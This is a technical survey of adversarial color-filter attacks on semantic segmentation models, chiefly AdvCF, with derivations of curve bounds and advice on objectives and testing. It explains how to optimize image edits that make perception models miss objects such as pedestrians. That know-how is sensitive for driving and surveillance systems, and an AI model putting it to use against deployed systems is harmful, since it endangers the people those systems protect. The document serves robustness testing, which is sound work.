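# Adversarial filter attacks on semantic segmentation models

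## Segmentation, adversarial images and filters

An adversarial filter is an ordinary-looking image edit, such as a change to the color curves, whose settings an attacker has optimized to make a neural network fail. Researchers first built such filters against image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, but the method also works against semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel. A filtered photo can make a segmentation model miss an object, detect one that isn't there or give one the wrong class. The direct evidence comes from a single study by Zhao, Liu and Larson, first posted in 2020 and later revised. In the final version, *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, they call the attack AdvCF (Adversarial Color Filter) and test it on four segmentation models that are now old.

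### What a segmentation model does

A classifier outputs a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. A segmentation model does this for every pixel, producing a segmentation map, which is a grid of predicted labels the size of the image. A street photo of 1024 by 512 pixels therefore gets 524,288 labels instead of one.

The two kinds of model are still closely related. In *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016) built segmentation models from existing classifiers. The last layers of classifiers at the time combined everything in the image and discarded position. Shelhamer and colleagues rewrote those layers as convolutions, which apply the same computation at every location, so the network produced a coarse grid of scores instead of a single set. They replaced the final classifying layer with one that scores 21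 classes at each grid cell, and enlarged the grid to the size of the image by interpolation. Connections from earlier, finer layers sharpened the outlines. Training on segmentation started from the weights the network had learned as a classifier.

Training differs less than one might expect. A classifier learns by reducing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. A segmentation model reduces the same quantity at all pixels together. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, write the loss as an average:

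$$J_{\mathrm{ss}}(f(x), y) = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{(i,j) \in I} J_{\mathrm{cls}}(f(x)_{ij},\, y_{ij})$$

Here $I$ is the set of pixel positions, $f(x)_{ij}$ is the model's output at position $(i,j)$, $y_{ij}$ is the label there, and $J_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the classification loss. Training changes the model's weights to lower the segmentation loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. An attacker can compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the image in the same way as for a classifier.

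The difference in use matters more. A classifier identifies what is in a picture, while a segmentation map also shows where it is, which is why Metzen and colleagues list automated driving, video surveillance and robotics among its uses. Errors in the map therefore have a location and a size. For example, a map can label the road, the sky and every building correctly but omit the pedestrian in front of the car.

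### Scoring a map

Because a map can be partly wrong, segmentation needs a graded score. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted region and the true region divided by the area that the two cover together. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of pixels of class $i$ that the model labels as class $j$, and let $t_i = \sum_j n_{ij}$ be the number of pixels that truly belong to class $i$. Then

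$$\mathrm{IoU}_i = \frac{n_{ii}}{t_i + \sum_j n_{ji} - n_{ii}}$$

The numerator is the number of pixels the model got right. The denominator is the number of true pixels plus the number of predicted ones, minus the overlap, which would otherwise count twice. If a photo has 100 person pixels and the model labels 100 pixels as person, 80 of them correctly, the IoU for person is 80 / (100 + 100 − 80), or 67%.

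The mean over all $n_{\mathrm{cl}}$ classes is the mIoU, in the form given by both Shelhamer and colleagues and the survey *Recent progress in semantic image segmentation* (2018):

$$\mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{1}{n_{\mathrm{cl}}} \sum_i \mathrm{IoU}_i$$

Averaging over classes keeps a large class from dominating the score. In Pascal VOC, a standard collection of internet photos with 21 classes, about three quarters of the labeled pixels are background. A model that classified every pixel as background would get about 75% of them right, but its mIoU would be under 4% because the other 20 classes would each score zero.

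Models start from different levels of accuracy, so a raw mIoU under attack says little about how much harm the attack did. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, divided one by the other, and Zhao and colleagues followed them:

$$\text{mIoU ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{mIoU\ on\ attacked\ images}}{\mathrm{mIoU\ on\ the\ originals}}$$

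A lower ratio means more damage. A model that falls from 70% to 35% has a ratio of 50%, and so does one that falls from 50% to 25%, although the first still performs better under attack.

### Separate noise or one rule

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong but a person still reads it correctly. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) sets two conditions on the changed image $x^*$. A person must see the same content as in the original, $\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x)$, and the model's output must differ, $F(x^*) \neq F(x)$. The second condition works well for a classifier, but a segmentation model's output $F(x)$ is a map with a label for every pixel, so a single flipped pixel would satisfy it. Attacks on segmentation therefore need a measure such as the mIoU ratio to judge whether they succeed.

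How an attacker finds $x^*$ depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a black-box attacker as one who can obtain only the model's inputs and outputs. The attacker can either query the model repeatedly or make the image on a substitute model they have full access to, hoping that it also fools the target. If it does, the attack is said to transfer.

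Most attacks on segmentation add noise. They choose a separate value $\delta_i$ for each pixel and keep every one of them small:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \max_i |\delta_i| \leq \varepsilon$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ is called the L-infinity limit because the largest change to any single value is the L-infinity norm of $\delta$. Color values usually run from 0 to 255, and under a limit of 2, no value changes by more than 2. The standard iterative attack, I-FGSM, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clips any change larger than $\varepsilon$ back to the limit, and repeats. Arnab and colleagues tried limits from 0.25 to 32. A limit of 0.25 caused errors in all the models they tested, and at 32 the noise was conspicuous.

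A filter works by a different rule. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, set the two side by side, here written for a single pixel $x_i$:

$$\text{noise: } x'_i = x_i + \delta_i$$
$$\text{one function: } x'_i = f(x_i)$$

In the second line, every pixel goes through the same $f$, so two pixels that had the same color before still match afterwards. This makes the attack less precise, since a global color filter cannot change a gray coat without also changing a road of the same gray behind it. But it can make large changes, because AdvCF limits how far each setting of the color curve may move and does not directly limit the change in a pixel. The first version of the study, *Adversarial Robustness Against Image Color Transformation within Parametric Filter Space* (2020), compares images made to fool a classifier. The filter at its usual settings altered about 97% of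 pixels, with a largest change of around 90 out of 255, while I-FGSM noise altered 39% of pixels, by at most 2.

Changing neighboring pixels by 90 in unrelated directions would ruin a photo. Laidlaw and Feizi explain that a uniform change of that size need not, because it preserves the relations between pixels, so shading and the boundaries of shapes survive, and a whole image can become much lighter or darker before anyone notices. People constantly see edited photos and rarely have the original for comparison, so Zhao and colleagues aim for images that look unsuspicious on their own, rather than the older aim of images indistinguishable from the original.

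Evidence on related attacks suggests that people may find such images suspicious. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 346 people, 196 of whom judged color attacks. None of the three color attacks passed for unmodified photos. AdvCF was not one of the three, and the target was a classifier already hardened against noise, which may have required stronger recoloring than an ordinary model would. Still, applying one color rule to all pixels does not guarantee a natural result, since a smooth color curve can turn skin green.

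### From noise to color, and from classifiers to maps

Noise attacks came to segmentation in 2017. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) adapted an iterative attack from classification to target a whole map of labels. They tried to erase people from the model's predictions on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from car-mounted cameras. The target map gave each pixel labeled as person the label of the nearest pixel of another class, and kept the model's predictions everywhere else. At a noise limit of about 10, the attack hid over 85% of person pixels while over 97% of the background kept its labels. This selectivity depends on the freedom to set each pixel separately.

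A month later, Metzen and colleagues removed the need to compute new noise for every photo. They optimized one pattern over a set of training images and found that it also worked on other images. One version removed pedestrians and left most of the segmentation map unchanged. Another made the model return nearly the same map for any input, so a burglar in view of a fixed camera might not appear in the map. In the same year, Xie and colleagues used noise to attack both segmentation and object detection.

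Arnab and colleagues then ran the first large evaluation, testing eight architectures on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. Some beliefs from classification did not hold for segmentation. Earlier work on small classification datasets had found networks with few parameters to be the most vulnerable, but E-Net, at 1.5 MB, was about as vulnerable as Dilated-Net, at 512.6 MB. High accuracy on clean images did not guarantee robustness either, since PSPNet scored best on Pascal VOC but was less robust than a multiscale version of DeepLab v2.

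In the later paper *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) attacked well-known segmentation models considered robust and found most of them far more sensitive to noise than earlier reports had suggested. Different models were often vulnerable to different attacks, so a good score against one attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. *FSPGD* (2025) includes tests of noise attacks on SegFormer and Mask2Former, newer designs that do not appear in the AdvCF study.

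Color attacks began separately, on classifiers. Hosseini and Poovendran shifted the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same random amounts, left brightness (the "value" channel) unchanged, and tried up to 1,000 shifts per image until the classifier failed. This reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, from 93.6% to 5.7% on the small photos of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The first shift was enough for more than 14% of images. Laidlaw and Feizi replaced the random shifts with gradients and a flexible color map, and reduced another CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 3.0%.

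When segmentation appears in the color literature of these years, it is often as a tool. *ColorFool* (2019) uses a segmentation model to find regions such as people and sky, where odd colors would stand out, and then attacks a classifier. Its conclusion lists attacks on segmentation as future work. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) also uses segmentation models to guide its recoloring. Neither paper gives evidence that recoloring a photo corrupts its segmentation map.

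Zhao, Liu and Larson first published a color-curve attack on classifiers called Adversarial Color Enhancement (ACE), which *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes alongside other color attacks. In November 2020 they posted a longer study, which kept the name ACE and reported the first test of segmentation models against color transformation. The final version of that study renames the attack AdvCF and gives the same segmentation scores with fewer decimals, so it reports the same experiment rather than a replication.

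### Reusing the method and reusing the image

"Classifier filters also work on segmentation" can mean two things, and the evidence supports only one of them.

Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to segmentation. They kept the color curve, replaced the classifier's loss with cross-entropy over the label map, and optimized the filter again against a segmentation model whose gradients they could compute. The attack worked on all four models, with mIoU ratios between about 28% and 45% on the model under attack.

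The second, stronger claim is that a photo already filtered to fool a classifier will also fool a segmentation model without further changes. Zhao and colleagues did not test this. They generated every image in their segmentation comparison using DeepLab-v3 or PSPNet, and tested transfer only between those segmentation models. Without an experiment, the claim is a guess. It has some support, since classifiers and segmentation models often share most of their layers, but a filter that changes one decision about a whole image need not change thousands of local ones.

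Even the first claim does not hold for classifier attacks in general. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) examines noise attacks that transform the image while they compute the noise. Three attacks that use large spatial transformations did poorly on segmentation in their original form, because the transformed image no longer lined up with its label map. They became effective once the framework corrected the misalignment, though their ranking still differed markedly from their ranking on classifiers. A color filter moves no pixels, so the label map still fits. However, the attacker still needs a segmentation model to optimize the filter against, and one who has only a classifier is relying on the untested claim.

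## Choosing the filter and setting its limits

Before choosing an objective, anyone testing a segmentation model against a filter has to decide which edits the attack may make and how large each may be, because the optimizer can only find the worst edit among those the filter allows. The color curve of AdvCF is the natural starting point, since it has published segmentation results and its limits are simple enough to work out by hand. However, Zhao and colleagues designed and tuned it on classifiers, so they made their choices using success rates based on mislabeled images rather than damaged segmentation maps.

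### The color curve

Photo editors such as Photoshop and Lightroom have a curves tool, which shows a line that maps input intensity to output intensity. A straight diagonal leaves the photo unchanged, and the user bends the line to brighten, darken or add contrast. AdvCF uses a simplified version, taken from an automatic retouching program, in which the line consists of $K$ straight pieces. Red, green and blue each have their own curve.

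Intensities run from 0 to 1, and the pieces divide that range equally. Piece $k$ has one setting, $\theta_k$. For an intensity $x$ that falls in piece $k$, the output is

$$F_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\mathrm{sum}}} + \big(Kx - (k-1)\big)\frac{\theta_k}{\theta_{\mathrm{sum}}}, \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{sum}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \theta_i$$

The sum adds the heights of all the pieces to the left of $x$, and the other term adds the part of piece $k$ that $x$ has covered. Dividing by $\theta_{\mathrm{sum}}$ keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. The attack starts with every setting at $1/K$, which gives $F_\theta(x) = x$ and leaves the photo unchanged.

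The slope of piece $k$ is $K\theta_k/\theta_{\mathrm{sum}}$. Raising $\theta_k$ steepens piece $k$ and flattens all the others, because it also raises $\theta_{\mathrm{sum}}$. This increases contrast in one band of intensities and reduces it everywhere else.

Take $K = 4$ with settings in the ratio 1:4:1:1, which add up to 7. An intensity of 0.40 lies in the second piece, 60% of the way from 0.25 to 0.50, so

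$$F(0.40) = \frac{1}{7} + 0.6 \cdot \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.486, \qquad F(0.50) = \frac{1}{7} + \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.714$$

Changing this one setting widens the gap between two intensities from 0.10 to 0.23. It also lowers an intensity of 0.25 to 0.143 and raises one of 0.75 to 0.857, so shadows get darker and highlights get brighter.

Since every setting is positive, the curve always rises, so a pixel with more red than its neighbor still has more red afterwards. The same is true of green and blue. The filter guarantees this order only within each channel. A gray pixel has equal amounts of all three colors, so applying a different curve to each channel will tint it. The filter can even reverse which of two differently colored pixels is brighter overall.

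### The search and its bound

To attack a classifier, Zhao and colleagues minimize the C&W loss, named after Carlini and Wagner. It works on logits, the raw scores a network computes before turning them into probabilities:

$$L_{\mathrm{CW}}(x') = \max\Big(Z(x')_l - \max_{i \neq l} Z(x')_i,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here $Z(x')_l$ is the logit of the original label $l$, and the inner maximum is the highest logit among the other labels. The loss is positive while the original label has the highest logit and turns negative once another label's logit exceeds it. The loss stops falling when that label leads by the constant $\kappa$. Ordinary cross-entropy gave similar results.

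Each iteration computes the gradient $g$ of this loss with respect to the curve settings, takes a step of fixed length $\alpha$ against it, and clips every setting to its allowed range:

$$\theta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(\theta - \alpha\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\; \frac{1}{K},\; \frac{\epsilon}{K}\right)$$

The algorithm then applies the new curves to the original photo, not to the previous result, so the edits do not accumulate. Zhao and colleagues usually ran 100 iterations with $\alpha = 1$, $K = 64$ and $\epsilon = 16$, which they considered a good trade-off between success and appearance.

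Each setting starts at its lower limit, $1/K$, so the attack flattens a piece of a curve by raising the settings of the other pieces. Multiplying all the settings of a curve by the same number doesn't change the curve, so only their ratios matter, and $\epsilon$ is the largest allowed ratio between two slopes on the same curve.

That makes the extremes easy to derive. The steepest piece possible has its own setting at the upper limit and the other 63 at the lower one. The flattest has the reverse:

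$$\text{steepest: } \frac{64 \cdot 16}{16 + 63} \approx 13, \qquad \text{flattest: } \frac{64}{1 + 63 \cdot 16} \approx 0.06$$

Slopes describe contrast, but a tester will also want to know how far a single intensity can move. To push an intensity $x$ up as far as possible, the attack sets all pieces below it to the upper limit and all pieces above it to the lower limit. With many pieces, the output is then close to $\epsilon x / (\epsilon x + 1 - x)$, and the largest possible shift over all $x$ is

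$$\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon} - 1}{\sqrt{\epsilon} + 1}$$

At $\epsilon = 16$ this comes to 0.6. An intensity of 0.2 can become 0.8, a jump of 153 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The same arithmetic for other bounds, with $K = 64$, gives:

| Bound $\epsilon$ | Steepest slope | Flattest slope | Largest shift (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 44 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 0.25 | 85 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 0.13 | 122 |
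| 16 | 13.0 | 0.06 | 153 |

These are the worst cases the bound permits. An actual attack has to find one curve per channel that works for the whole image, and the largest changes measured on classifier images were around 90, well below 153.

With 64 pieces and three channels, the filter attack controls 192 numbers, whatever the image size. A noise attack controls 268,203 numbers on a photo of 299 by 299 pixels and about 1.6 million on a street scene of 1024 by 512. Having so few numbers to adjust is the main reason to expect a filter to be the weaker attack on a given model. It is also why a person could reproduce the result in photo editing software.

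The hard bound was a later addition. In the original conference version, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, used the same curve but discouraged large edits with a penalty:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\mathrm{CW}}(F_\theta(x)) + \lambda \sum_i \left(\theta_i - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

This version (ACE) fooled Inception-V3, a standard image classifier, on 93.2% of photos, with $\lambda = 5$ and up to 500 iterations. The attack can make a large edit whenever the gain in loss outweighs the penalty, so the edit's strength can't be known in advance. This hardly matters to an attacker, but a tester needs the bound to state how much editing the model withstands.

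### How well it works on classifiers

With the usual settings, AdvCF fooled Inception-V3 on 88.7% of 1,000 photos from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. It fooled the other four classifiers in the study on 94.9% to 99.5% of the photos. Xie, He and Fang (2023), in *RetouchUAA*, later ran AdvCF on photos from the same competition and measured 87.9% on Inception-V3, so the figure does not depend on one group's setup.

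I-FGSM noise reached 100%. Zhao and colleagues had tuned all the rival attacks to fool unseen classifiers about as often as AdvCF did, which for I-FGSM meant a noise limit of 16. The comparison is fair for attacks matched in this way, but it doesn't rank them at equal visibility. It is hard to see how any test could, because the attacks change a photo so differently.

Relaxing $\epsilon$ raised the success rate, as did adding pieces at a fixed $\epsilon$, because the curve could then treat narrower bands of intensity differently. Reducing the number of pieces from 64 to 8 cut run time by 25% and lowered the success rate by 15%. The attack took only 12 seconds per photo on a single Tesla P100, an older data-center GPU, or about one second in batches of 25.

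Zhao and colleagues also tried drawing settings uniformly at random from the allowed range instead of using the gradient. This did much worse than AdvCF under the same bound, even with ten times as many trials, and dividing the curve into more pieces made it even harder to find one that worked.

Random color curves with many pieces tend to be weak because the height of the curve at any point depends on the sum of the settings to its left, and a sum of many random numbers is usually close to its average. With 64 pieces and $\epsilon = 16$, a random curve typically shifts the middle intensity by about 8 levels out of 255, although the bound permits a shift of up to 153. With 4 pieces, the typical shift is around 30. Nearly all random curves with many pieces are close to a straight diagonal, and random draws almost never reach the corners of the range, where the strong edits lie. Testing a segmentation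 model on a few thousand random color curves therefore gives only weak evidence that it is robust.

### Other filters

Other attacks make different trade-offs between the freedom to change an image and how the image looks. Most of their results come from different classifiers and photos, so only rough comparisons are possible.

Hosseini and Poovendran's hue-and-saturation shift is the smallest filter, with only two numbers for the entire image, which is few enough for random search to work. In *ColorFool*'s reimplementation, the attack fooled the classifier ResNet50 on 88.9% of ImageNet photos. But it rotates every hue by the same amount, so a shift large enough to matter usually gives people and plants unnatural colors.

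ColorFool was an attempt to fix this. It works in the Lab color space, which separates lightness from two color channels, and changes only the color channels. It uses a segmentation model to find people, vegetation, sky and water. It keeps people's colors and randomly shifts those of vegetation, sky and water within natural-looking ranges. The rest of the picture can take any color. The shifts start small and grow with each failed trial. ColorFool fooled ResNet50 on 91.7% of photos in its own paper's tests, while Zhao and colleagues got 60.2% on Inception-V3 with 500 trials per photo, at 40 seconds each. They also saw artifacts where the segmentation model had outlined a region badly.

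Those artifacts matter when ColorFool is used against a segmentation model, because shifting each region's color separately adds new color edges along the outlines that another segmentation model predicted. These edges might improve the target's segmentation, or they might cause errors where the outlines are wrong. Either way, the result would mix the effect of the color change with the quality of the helper model's masks.

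Natural Color Fool also recolors region by region and has the same complication. According to *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), its main improvement over ColorFool is more realistic color. (That paper uses the name "AdvCF" for the color film attack, an unrelated method that puts a colored film in front of the camera.)

ReColorAdv, Laidlaw and Feizi's attack, applies one rule to the whole image, but that rule is more flexible than a color curve. A curve adjusts each channel separately, whereas ReColorAdv maps each full color to a new one. It could raise the red value of a pink wall without changing that of a gray road, even if both started with the same amount of red, while a red curve would have to change both equally. The attack stores the map as a grid of sample colors, interpolates between them, and penalizes neighboring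 grid points that move in different directions. *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (2023) notes that it can work in RGB or in CIELUV, a color space designed to match perceived color differences, and that combining it with noise widens the range of possible changes.

ReColorAdv reached 90.0% on Inception-V3, taking 15 seconds per photo. It adjusts the settings of a map but limits the change in each pixel. Zhao and colleagues object that this mismatch prevents a systematic analysis. The objection is fair if the question is how much editing a model tolerates, but a per-pixel limit is arguably more convenient for comparing a filter with noise.

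cAdv, from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), removes the color from a photo and has a pretrained colorization network put it back. The attack optimizes the color hints that the network receives. Lightness stays the same, and the new colors are smooth and tend to follow object boundaries. In one example, the attack aimed for the label "golf cart" and gave the whole image a green tint, which can push a classifier toward that label because real golf-cart photos usually contain a lot of green grass. cAdv fooled Inception-V3 on 93.0% of photos, but the colorization network accepts only images of 224 by 224 pixels. Street scenes are far larger, and shrinking one to that size would wipe out distant pedestrians before the attack even began.

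*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* presents FilterFool, which trains a network to imitate an ordinary filter, such as gamma correction or detail enhancement, while also fooling a classifier. One part of the loss compares the network's changes to the photo with those of the real filter. Another part pushes the prediction out of the original label's group, so that mistaking one breed of dog for another does not count as success. Grouping labels makes sense for segmentation too, where confusing a car with a truck matters less than confusing it with the road. The paper mentions grouping the Cityscapes labels this way, but its experiments cover only three ImageNet classifiers. Because FilterFool only imitates a filter, its output may not be an edit that a few sliders could reproduce.

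FilterFool is also slow. In *ALA*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022) needed more than 100 hours to run it and about 5 hours to run their own attack, which applies an AdvCF-style curve to the lightness channel of Lab and leaves color unchanged. Their attack was less successful when the curve had to rise throughout, fooling ResNet50 on 84.3% of photos. Allowing the curve to fall in places raised this to 94.2%, and starting from random settings as well raised it to 99.0%.

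Huang and colleagues argue that people accept odd patterns of light and shade, because adding a lamp to a room can reverse which surfaces are brighter, but would not accept the same freedom with color. The unconstrained images still looked bad, with overexposed and underexposed areas and large patches of nearly equal lightness. They improved when output lightness had to stay within the range of the original photo and a penalty kept the curve from going flat. With both limits, the attack still succeeded on 97.5% of photos.

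*RetouchUAA*, by contrast, uses more kinds of edit. It divides a photo into five soft regions based on its main colors and applies up to 30 retouching steps to each, such as changes to hue or white balance. The attack learns which operation to use at each step and how strongly to apply it. A separate network, trained on professionally retouched photos, steers the result toward a normal style. *RetouchUAA* reached 98.6% on Inception-V3 in the comparison where AdvCF reached 87.9%, and it scored better on an automatic measure of image quality.

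The 2023 version of *RetouchUAA* tests only object and scene classifiers. Xie, He and colleagues (2025) have since published a journal version, which is worth checking before calling the attack untested on segmentation.

Blur differs from all of these because it mixes neighboring pixels. Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, replace each pixel with a weighted average of others along a simulated motion path. When every pixel had its own weights, the attack fooled Inception-V3 on 89.2% of photos, but the images looked noisy. Making the blur look natural required one set of weights for the main object and another for the background, which lowered the success rate to 65.6%.

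Motion blur, unlike a color change, smears object outlines. In the standard configuration, Guo and colleagues let the object and the background each shift by up to 40% of the image size. The original label map then no longer matches the smeared outlines exactly, so even a perfect segmentation model would lose some mIoU. A tester would have to redraw the labels or exclude the smeared areas from the score.

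*Almost for Free* (2026) describes a simpler, related method. It optimizes one small grid of weights, applies it everywhere in the image and adds the result to the photo. Adding more such filters doesn't help, since their sum is another filter of the same kind. Because the filter has few weights, the attack needs fewer training images to find an effective filter.

| Filter | Changes | Keeps | Search | Known segmentation test |
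|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color curves (AdvCF) | Each color channel | Order within a channel | Gradient, 12 s per photo | Yes, four models |
| Hue and saturation shift | All hues by one amount | HSV value channel | Random, up to 1,000 tries | None |
| ColorFool | Color, by region | Lightness, color of people | Random, 40 s per photo | None |
| Natural Color Fool | Color, by region | Shapes | Needs region masks | None |
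| ReColorAdv | Full colors, one map | Equal colors stay equal | Gradient, 15 s per photo | None |
| cAdv | Color, through a network | Lightness | Gradient, 15 s per photo | None |
| FilterFool | Whatever the imitated filter changes | Approximate look of that filter | Trains a network, slow | None |
| Lightness curve (ALA) | Lightness | Lab color channels | Gradient, 100 iterations | None |
| *RetouchUAA* | Many properties, by region | A normal retouching style | Gradient, up to 1,000 iterations | None in the 2023 version |
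| Motion blur | Sharpness and position | Smooth motion of object and background | Gradient, 10 iterations | None |

### Picking a filter and a bound

The color curve is the best choice for a first test, since the existing label map still applies and there are published scores to compare with. After that, the filter should match the threat. A model that processes photos from social media will meet edited colors, so curves or *RetouchUAA* are suitable. For a camera on a car, changes in light are more plausible than unnatural colors such as a purple road, so a lightness curve is more realistic, preferably one that always rises. A high success rate against classifiers is a poor reason to pick a filter, since no one has shown that filters rank the same way against segmentation models.

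$K = 64$ and $\epsilon = 16$ are reasonable upper settings because the published results use them. It is better to test several values of $\epsilon$, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and report the loss of accuracy at each. The run at $\epsilon = 1$ checks the software. The filter's settings can't change at that bound, so the photo stays the same and any loss of accuracy comes from a bug or from the way the program loads and saves images. $K$ belongs in the report too, because the same $\epsilon$ allows different edits at different values of $K$. At $\epsilon = 16$, the steepest slope is 5.6 with 8 pieces and 13 with 64, although the largest shift is almost the same.

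If the bound is too loose, the attack can destroy content that it is supposed to leave readable. With $\epsilon = 16$, for example, the lower 32 pieces of each curve can sit at the lower limit and the upper 32 at the upper limit, which shrinks the darker half of the range to about 15 levels out of 255. A pedestrian in dark clothes at intensity 30, in front of a road at 50, then differs from the road by only about 2 levels. A person looking at this image would miss the pedestrian too, so a model that does so isn't making the kind of mistake that an adversarial image is meant to cause.

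Rounding adds to the loss when the program saves the image. Each of the 64 pieces covers four of the 256 levels in a normal image file, and at the flattest slope all four can become the same value. At the steepest slope, neighboring levels end up 13 apart, and a smooth sky breaks into visible bands. Testers should save the filtered image as an ordinary file and reload it before scoring it, since the model would receive it in that form.

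The practical safeguard is to look at images from the most extreme runs and keep the largest bound at which people can still outline the objects being scored. The bound has to be chosen before anyone sees the model's results, because afterward it is too easy to pick one that gives the preferred answer.

A bound that is too tight causes an error that is harder to notice, because a low damage score looks like robustness. The score may only mean that the bound kept the filter from changing enough, or that the optimizer handled the small range badly. At $\epsilon = 2$ and $K = 64$, each setting has a range of about 0.016. A step of length 1, spread evenly over 192 settings, moves each of them by about 0.07. The settings would jump between their limits and skip the values in between, so a tighter bound needs a smaller step. Zhao and colleagues used a step of 0.1 with $\epsilon = 8$ on the small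 CIFAR-10 images.

Two comparisons help catch a failed search. Damage should grow as $\epsilon$ grows, because every curve allowed at a tighter bound is also allowed at a looser one. If the damage stays level while the model is still mostly accurate, the optimizer is the first thing to check. The attack should also do clearly more damage than random curves under the same bound, as it did on classifiers. If it doesn't, the gradients are probably not reaching the curve settings.

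## Writing the attack objective for a label at every pixel

For segmentation, Zhao and colleagues changed only AdvCF's loss, from the C&W loss on one label to cross-entropy averaged over the label map:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a=1}^{N} \ell_a, \qquad \ell_a = -\log p_a$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels and $p_a$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class of pixel $a$ in the filtered image.

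The new loss also reverses the direction of the search. The published algorithm steps against the gradient because the C&W loss falls as an attack succeeds. Cross-entropy rises as the segmentation map gets worse, so the minus sign in the update has to become a plus.

Zhao and colleagues give the new loss without restating the update. Anyone who puts this loss into the published algorithm without other changes will build a filter that improves the segmentation, so the model will look robust. A quick way to catch this error is to check that the loss rises over the first few small steps.

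The loss requires the true label of every pixel, which an attacker rarely has. The attacker can instead use the labels the model predicts for the unfiltered photo, but is then also trying to change predictions that were already wrong.

### How one setting collects gradient from every pixel

*Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation* (Zhong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler color edit. It changes six numbers per image, the mean and standard deviation of each color channel, by gradient ascent on the same cross-entropy. It uses the results as training images, not as attacks. Raising a channel's mean shifts every pixel value in that channel by the same amount, so the gradient for the mean is the sum of the gradients for those pixel values.

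A color curve works the same way, except that pixels count by different amounts. For one channel, let $g_j = \partial L / \partial x'_j$ be the gradient at filtered pixel $j$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k} = \sum_{j} g_j\, \frac{\partial F_\theta(x_j)}{\partial \theta_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial F_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{s_k(x) - F_\theta(x)}{\theta_{\mathrm{sum}}}$$

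where $s_k(x)$ is the fraction of piece $k$ that lies below intensity $x$. It is 1 for a pixel brighter than the whole piece and 0 for a darker one. Raising $\theta_k$ therefore brightens the pixels above piece $k$ and darkens those below it. On the unedited photo, raising a setting in the middle of the range moves a pixel at 0.8 up at a rate of 0.2 and a pixel at 0.2 down at the same rate. Only pure black and pure white stay put, so nearly all the pixels of a street scene contribute to each of the 64 settings in a channel.

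The formula can also be used to test the code. Only the ratios between a curve's settings matter, so $\sum_k \theta_k\, \partial L/\partial \theta_k$ must be zero for each channel before clipping.

Because the settings are shared, a change that raises the loss on one object can lower it on another. Suppose a pixel on a gray coat and a pixel on the road behind it both have a red value of 0.4. The gradient of the loss with respect to red is +3 at the coat pixel and −2 at the road pixel, in arbitrary units. Both pixels go through the same point on the curve, so their gradients add up to +1. The filter therefore adds red to both, which makes the prediction for the coat worse even though it improves the one for the road.

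A noise attack would add red to the coat and remove it from the road. Conflicts can still arise between neighboring labels, because a network's prediction at one pixel depends on the pixels around it, so the noise value that works best for one label may not work best for its neighbor. But the attack can change two distant objects differently even if they share a color.

AdvCF divides the gradient by its length before each step, so the step is equally long whether the pixels' gradients agree or almost cancel out. When they almost cancel, the small remainder sets the step's direction, so the weight given to each pixel becomes important.

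### When to stop and which image to keep

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes, and the published AdvCF algorithm returns an image "that is adversarial." No single label change marks success against a segmentation model, because the map can be partly wrong. It might be 10% wrong after five iterations and 40% wrong after fifty. *SegPAR* (2026), which describes an attack that changes few pixels and uses only the predicted labels, notes that a wrong pixel can also revert to its original class or switch between wrong classes. The attack therefore compares each pixel's label with the initial prediction, not with the previous step.

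Some noise attacks aim to make a set share of pixels wrong. DAG, the 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues, stops when every targeted pixel is wrong or when it reaches an iteration limit, which was 200 in the tests of Halmosi and colleagues. ALMAProx, another attack in those tests, searches for the smallest noise that makes 99% of pixels wrong. A filter would probably never reach such thresholds, since AdvCF left the four models with 28% to 45% of their original mIoU. A fixed number of iterations is more practical for a filter attack.

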